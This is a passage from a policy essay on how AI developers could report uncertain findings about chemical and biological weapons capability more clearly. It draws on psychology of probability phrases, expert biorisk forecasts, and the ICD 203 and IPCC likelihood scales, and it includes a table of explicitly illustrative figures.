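Teigen and Brun later studied how probability phrases direct attention. "Some possibility" makes people think about an event happening, while "quite uncertain" makes them think about it not happening. In one experiment, people recommended a medical treatment with "some possibility" of success but not one whose success was "quite uncertain", even though they judged the two phrases to mean the same probability.

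"We cannot rule out that the model could help a novice" seems to point towards danger, and someone explaining it would naturally list worrying results. "We have no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice" seems to point away from danger, so the natural explanation would be the model's failures. If Teigen and Brun's result carries over, readers would be more willing to support safeguards after reading the first wording, which is Anthropic's, than the second, which is OpenAI's, even if both companies had the same evidence.

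The direction of a phrase also matters when several sources agree. Other experiments have found that when two people say "there is a chance", listeners infer a higher probability than either statement suggests alone. When both use a phrase that points the other way, such as "it is not certain", listeners infer a lower one. A policymaker who reads that several companies could not rule out a danger may therefore think it more likely with each company. Some of that increase would be justified if the companies had gathered independent evidence. But developers use some of the same tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, so their doubts partly come from the same source.

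Budescu and colleagues studied a more formal vocabulary in 2009, using sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They asked readers for a lower limit, an upper limit and a best estimate of the probability the IPCC meant by each of four terms, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Readers' estimates were consistently closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. If people treat "cannot rule out" the same way, they will overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones.

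The IPCC had assigned a range of probabilities to each term, so Budescu and colleagues could check readers' answers against those ranges. AI developers have given no such range for "cannot rule out". If a reader takes the phrase to mean a 40% chance, that may be far from what the developer believes, but it doesn't contradict anything the developer wrote.

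## How could the finding be reported more clearly?

Readers who see only "we cannot rule it out" have to guess how likely the developer thinks the capability is and why the developer acted. Anthropic has begun to publish overall levels of risk. Forecasters, intelligence agencies and climate scientists have reported uncertainty for longer, and developers could borrow their methods.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

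Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic says each report will explain how its models' capabilities, possible routes to harm and safeguards fit together, and will assess the overall risk. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to explain how that model changes the analysis.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones "low (with substantial uncertainty)". These levels concern harm, which most readers care about more than capability. "Very low but not negligible" also excludes more than "cannot rule out" does. Someone who thought an attack was likely could truthfully say they couldn't rule it out, but couldn't truthfully call the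 risk very low.

Anthropic did not say what probability counts as "very low", or over what period. The card also gives two meanings of "catastrophic risk". In Anthropic's own policy, the term refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. In its framework for complying with regulations, the term includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people. A yearly chance of one in 1,000 might seem tolerable for an incident of that size, but hardly anyone would call it very low for human extinction.

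Anthropic considered the risk from known weapons very low because of its classifiers and other safeguards, and the risk from novel weapons low mainly because the model lacked the necessary abilities. Since these reasons differ, the two risk levels don't show which kind of weapon the model would help with more if it had no safeguards.

In its log of policy changes, Anthropic says that Risk Reports "quantify risk" across its deployed models. The levels in the Mythos Preview card improve on "cannot rule out", but they are still expressed in words rather than numbers.

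### Expert forecasts

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the numerical probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how those estimates would change if AI models gained certain abilities, or if companies and governments took certain precautions.

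| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

A jailbreak is a way to get around a model's safeguards. The last row suggests that experts expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk.

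The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. Enabling half of non-experts to make a virus is much more direct evidence of danger than a high test score, yet it raised the median slightly less. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent, but the mismatch is a reason not to give small differences between them much weight.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that OpenAI's o3 had already matched a top team on the test by April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, their forecasts implied that the median expert's estimate should then have risen to 1.5%. But when Forecasting Research Institute later put a similar question to 77 people for its study of Active Site's laboratory trial, the median was again 0.3%. The two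 medians are only roughly comparable, because the panels were different and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, the comparison suggests that the test score mattered less to forecasters once a model had achieved it.

The 0.3% figure is also not the risk from AI, because "human-caused" in the later survey included laboratory accidents, many of which would not involve a language model. The change between rows is more relevant. An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year if each epidemic kills 100,000 people.

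A GovAI report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates AI's contribution more directly. It considers a model that raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that also produces significant results in a study of attack planning. Such a model might raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The estimate therefore assumes an average of two million deaths per epidemic (10,000 divided by 0.5%). Readers who find that too high can recalculate with another figure, which they couldn't do if the report had only called the risk "very low".

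Developers could report which of the forecasters' conditions a model has met and let outsiders estimate how this affects the risk of an epidemic.

### Separating likelihood from confidence

US intelligence agencies and the IPCC both report how likely something is separately from how good the evidence is. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ICD 203), lists seven likelihood terms with a probability range for each, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgement, based on their reasoning and the quantity and quality of their sources, but they must not do so in the same sentence as a likelihood.

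*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the IPCC's version. It also has seven main likelihood terms, but their ranges overlap, so "unlikely" means 0–33% and "very unlikely" means 0–10%. Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree. Readers are not supposed to treat it as a probability. If the evidence is limited and experts disagree, IPCC authors describe this without choosing a confidence level.

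Either scale would distinguish the three assessors from the earlier example, who would all report that they cannot rule the capability out.

| Assessor's probability | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | almost no chance | very unlikely |
| 20% | very unlikely or unlikely (the ranges meet at 20%) | unlikely |
| 70% | likely | likely |

The terms work less well for rare disasters. The forecast of 0.3% is below the lowest range in ICD 203. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" covers 0% to 1%, so it would describe both this forecast and a risk a thousand times smaller. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that readers may interpret the terms differently when the consequences seem more serious, and they prefer an explicit probability range when there is enough information to give one. An AI developer that wrote "almost no chance" would also have to explain why it was paying for safeguards.

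Confidence levels have caused more trouble, and the 2015 rule about separate sentences did not end the confusion. NIU (2024), a paper from the National Intelligence University based on information up to April 2019, reports that the original 2007 directive required confidence levels without defining them. Agencies chose different criteria, and analysts seemed to default to "moderate". The paper also points out that much of the same evidence determines both likelihood and confidence, so it would make no sense, for example, to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then express low confidence in that judgement.

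Some analysts also find the likelihood scale impractical. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny percentage of them used the ICD 203 framework, which would limit how much the scale helps readers. The contributor also complains that it requires judgements to within five percentage points, but this is overstated, since five of the seven ranges are at least ten points wide.

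The IPCC has had similar difficulties. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes that the panel had not updated its framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC authors. About 81% of the physical scientists said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with 52% of the life scientists. Authors gave a likelihood term a wider range of probabilities when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", although the guidance defines each term by a fixed range.

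These problems are a good reason for a developer to explain its confidence in a sentence instead of choosing a level. "One good trial could move our estimate from 20% to 2% or 70%" is more informative than "moderate confidence". ICD 203 already calls for analysts to state what evidence would change their judgement and to explain any change from an earlier one. If Anthropic had followed the second rule for Claude Opus 4, it would have had to say how much of the change since Claude Sonnet 3.7 came from signs of danger and how much from the loss of reassuring tests.

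### Warning levels below the threshold

A 2026 proposal would change what developers report on by adding warning levels below thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2, which would remain as limits. The change is meant to counter the bias towards "not crossed" verdicts when a capability is hard to measure.

The warning levels would instead depend on measurable results, such as how quickly participants in an uplift trial complete a task or how much an expert has to correct the model's work. Each level would concern a particular bottleneck in the process, perhaps with separate levels for knowledge and practical execution. Developers would commit in advance to which results trigger stronger safeguards. Once a model reached a level, its developer would have to add those safeguards or justify not doing so.

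Google DeepMind's "early alert threshold" already works somewhat like this, because it let the company report something definite about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think while investigating further.

The proposal does not define the warning levels, and choosing them would be difficult. In Active Site's trial, people with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average than people without it, but no more of them completed the core tasks. A warning level based on time might have triggered stronger safeguards, while one based on completion would not have. Developers could reasonably want the earlier warning, but they would have to accept more false alarms.

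Small trials would also remain a problem. Suppose the warning level is a 25% reduction in task time, and a trial finds a 20% reduction, with an interval from 5% to 35%. The developer could not rule out that the model had reached the warning level. A larger trial could settle that question, though, unlike the question of what "significantly" means.

Committing to a number in advance helps only if the number makes sense. The upper limit in Anthropic's planning trial of Opus 4 seems to have been impossible to reach. Outside reviewers could have caught this if they had seen the scoring rules before the trial.

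### The Opus 4 finding in separate parts

The table shows how Anthropic could have reported its finding on Opus 4. The wording and some of the numbers are invented, as explained in the last column.

| Part | Statement | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | "People using the model scored 2.5 times as high on written plans as people with only the internet (95% interval: 1.75 to 3.6). Our limit was 2.8. Every plan contained a critical failure, and nobody did laboratory work." | Anthropic's results; the interval assumes nine people per group and that "±" is a standard deviation |
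| Probability | "We think there is a 20% chance that the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or use a weapon, and an 80% chance that it cannot. Our assessors' estimates ranged from 5% to 50%." | Illustrative |
| Burden of proof | "Our policy requires ASL-3 unless we show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. We take this to mean a probability below 5%." | The rule is Anthropic's; the 5% is illustrative |
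| Action | "We are adding ASL-3 safeguards, which will cost about $20 million a year and block some legitimate questions. We will reconsider if a larger trial puts the whole interval below 2.8." | The safeguards are real; the cost and the condition are illustrative |

The second row gives both the 20% and the 80% because the IPCC's guidance recommends stating both the chance that something is true and the chance that it isn't. This should reduce the effect of wording that draws readers' attention only to danger or only to safety.

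A critic can accept one part of the statement and reject another. Someone might agree with the 20% but think a company should need stronger evidence before it restricts biologists' questions. Another critic might accept the 5% rule but argue that a written exercise with nine people per group can't support an estimate as high as 20%. If 5% is also the action threshold, the $20 million implies that the safeguards would avert about $400 million of harm a year if the capability is real, which critics could also dispute.

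The last row also includes what would change the decision. A developer that published this condition but never ran a larger trial would have to explain why.

Few journalists would quote all four parts. Most errors in reports on Opus 4 were in headlines and background sentences, so a developer should also supply a short version: "There is about a one-in-five chance that this model could significantly help a novice make a weapon, and we think that is high enough to justify safeguards." A headline writer could still leave out the number, but that would be a more obvious mistake than changing "might" to "can".

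### Objections to publishing numbers

Critics can fairly say that 20% looks more precise than the evidence allows. Among forecasters in the institute's later survey, the middle half of estimates for a major outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The median of 0.3% alone doesn't show this disagreement. US intelligence has met the same objection. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the probability of its judgements and letters for confidence in its sources, but it ended the trial, according to NIU.

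Publishing the range answers much of this objection. Describing the risk in words doesn't remove the disagreement either, because people with estimates of 0.005% and 1% might both call it "very low". Numbers also let forecasters find out they were wrong. Before learning the results of Active Site's trial, the median virologist predicted that 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster predicted 16%. The result was 5.2%. After learning this, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

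Nobody could check a yearly estimate of 0.3% in this way, because such an outbreak would occur only about once in 330 years. A 20% chance that a model can "significantly" help would also be hard to check. Developers could make their judgement easier to test by also predicting the result of their next trial, such as a 20% chance that the model will at least double the share of novices who complete a harmless task.

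Publishing more detail might also help attackers. Developers could still publish the number of participants, the interval and the assessors' probabilities, because these contain no biological information. Warning levels are more sensitive, because a company that announced exactly which bottleneck its model had removed might show an attacker where to use the model. The company could publish the level and give the details only to reviewers.

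Legal and commercial risks are harder to dismiss. Anthropic lists legal compliance and intellectual property among its possible reasons for redacting Risk Reports. After an attack, lawyers could quote a company's 20% estimate as proof that it knew of the danger. But "cannot rule out" already shows that the company knew of the possibility, and a published calculation might help it show that its response was reasonable. Customers might also prefer a competitor that had published no estimate, even if its model was just as capable. This disadvantage would mostly disappear if every developer had to report in the same form. California, New York and the EU have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and future rules could specify how to state a finding.

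The most serious objection is that a developer could choose a number that suits it. If its policy required safeguards at 5%, it could save $20 million a year by reporting 4% instead of 6%, and no outsider could prove that 4% was wrong. The pressure could also affect honest assessors. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that their estimates can stay too close to earlier ones. They suggest that each member write down an estimate before the group discussion. Publishing all the estimates would make it harder for a developer to settle on a convenient one.

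Outside review would be a stronger check. Anthropic plans to appoint expert reviewers without major conflicts of interest, give them unredacted or minimally redacted access to a Risk Report, and have them publicly assess its reasoning and decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic's policy did not yet require this for its models, but the company was running pilots. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to approve the choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for Anthropic to pick sympathetic ones. By contrast, the outsiders who reviewed the CB-2 verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 had to work from public evidence.

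Reviewers with full access could write down their own probability before seeing the developer's, and the developer could publish both. If the reviewers put the chance at 30% and the developer put it at 4%, readers would learn of a serious disagreement without learning anything useful to an attacker. If the two estimates matched, readers would have less reason to suspect that the developer had chosen a convenient number. But both estimates would depend on the same small trial, so their agreement would not narrow the trial's interval.
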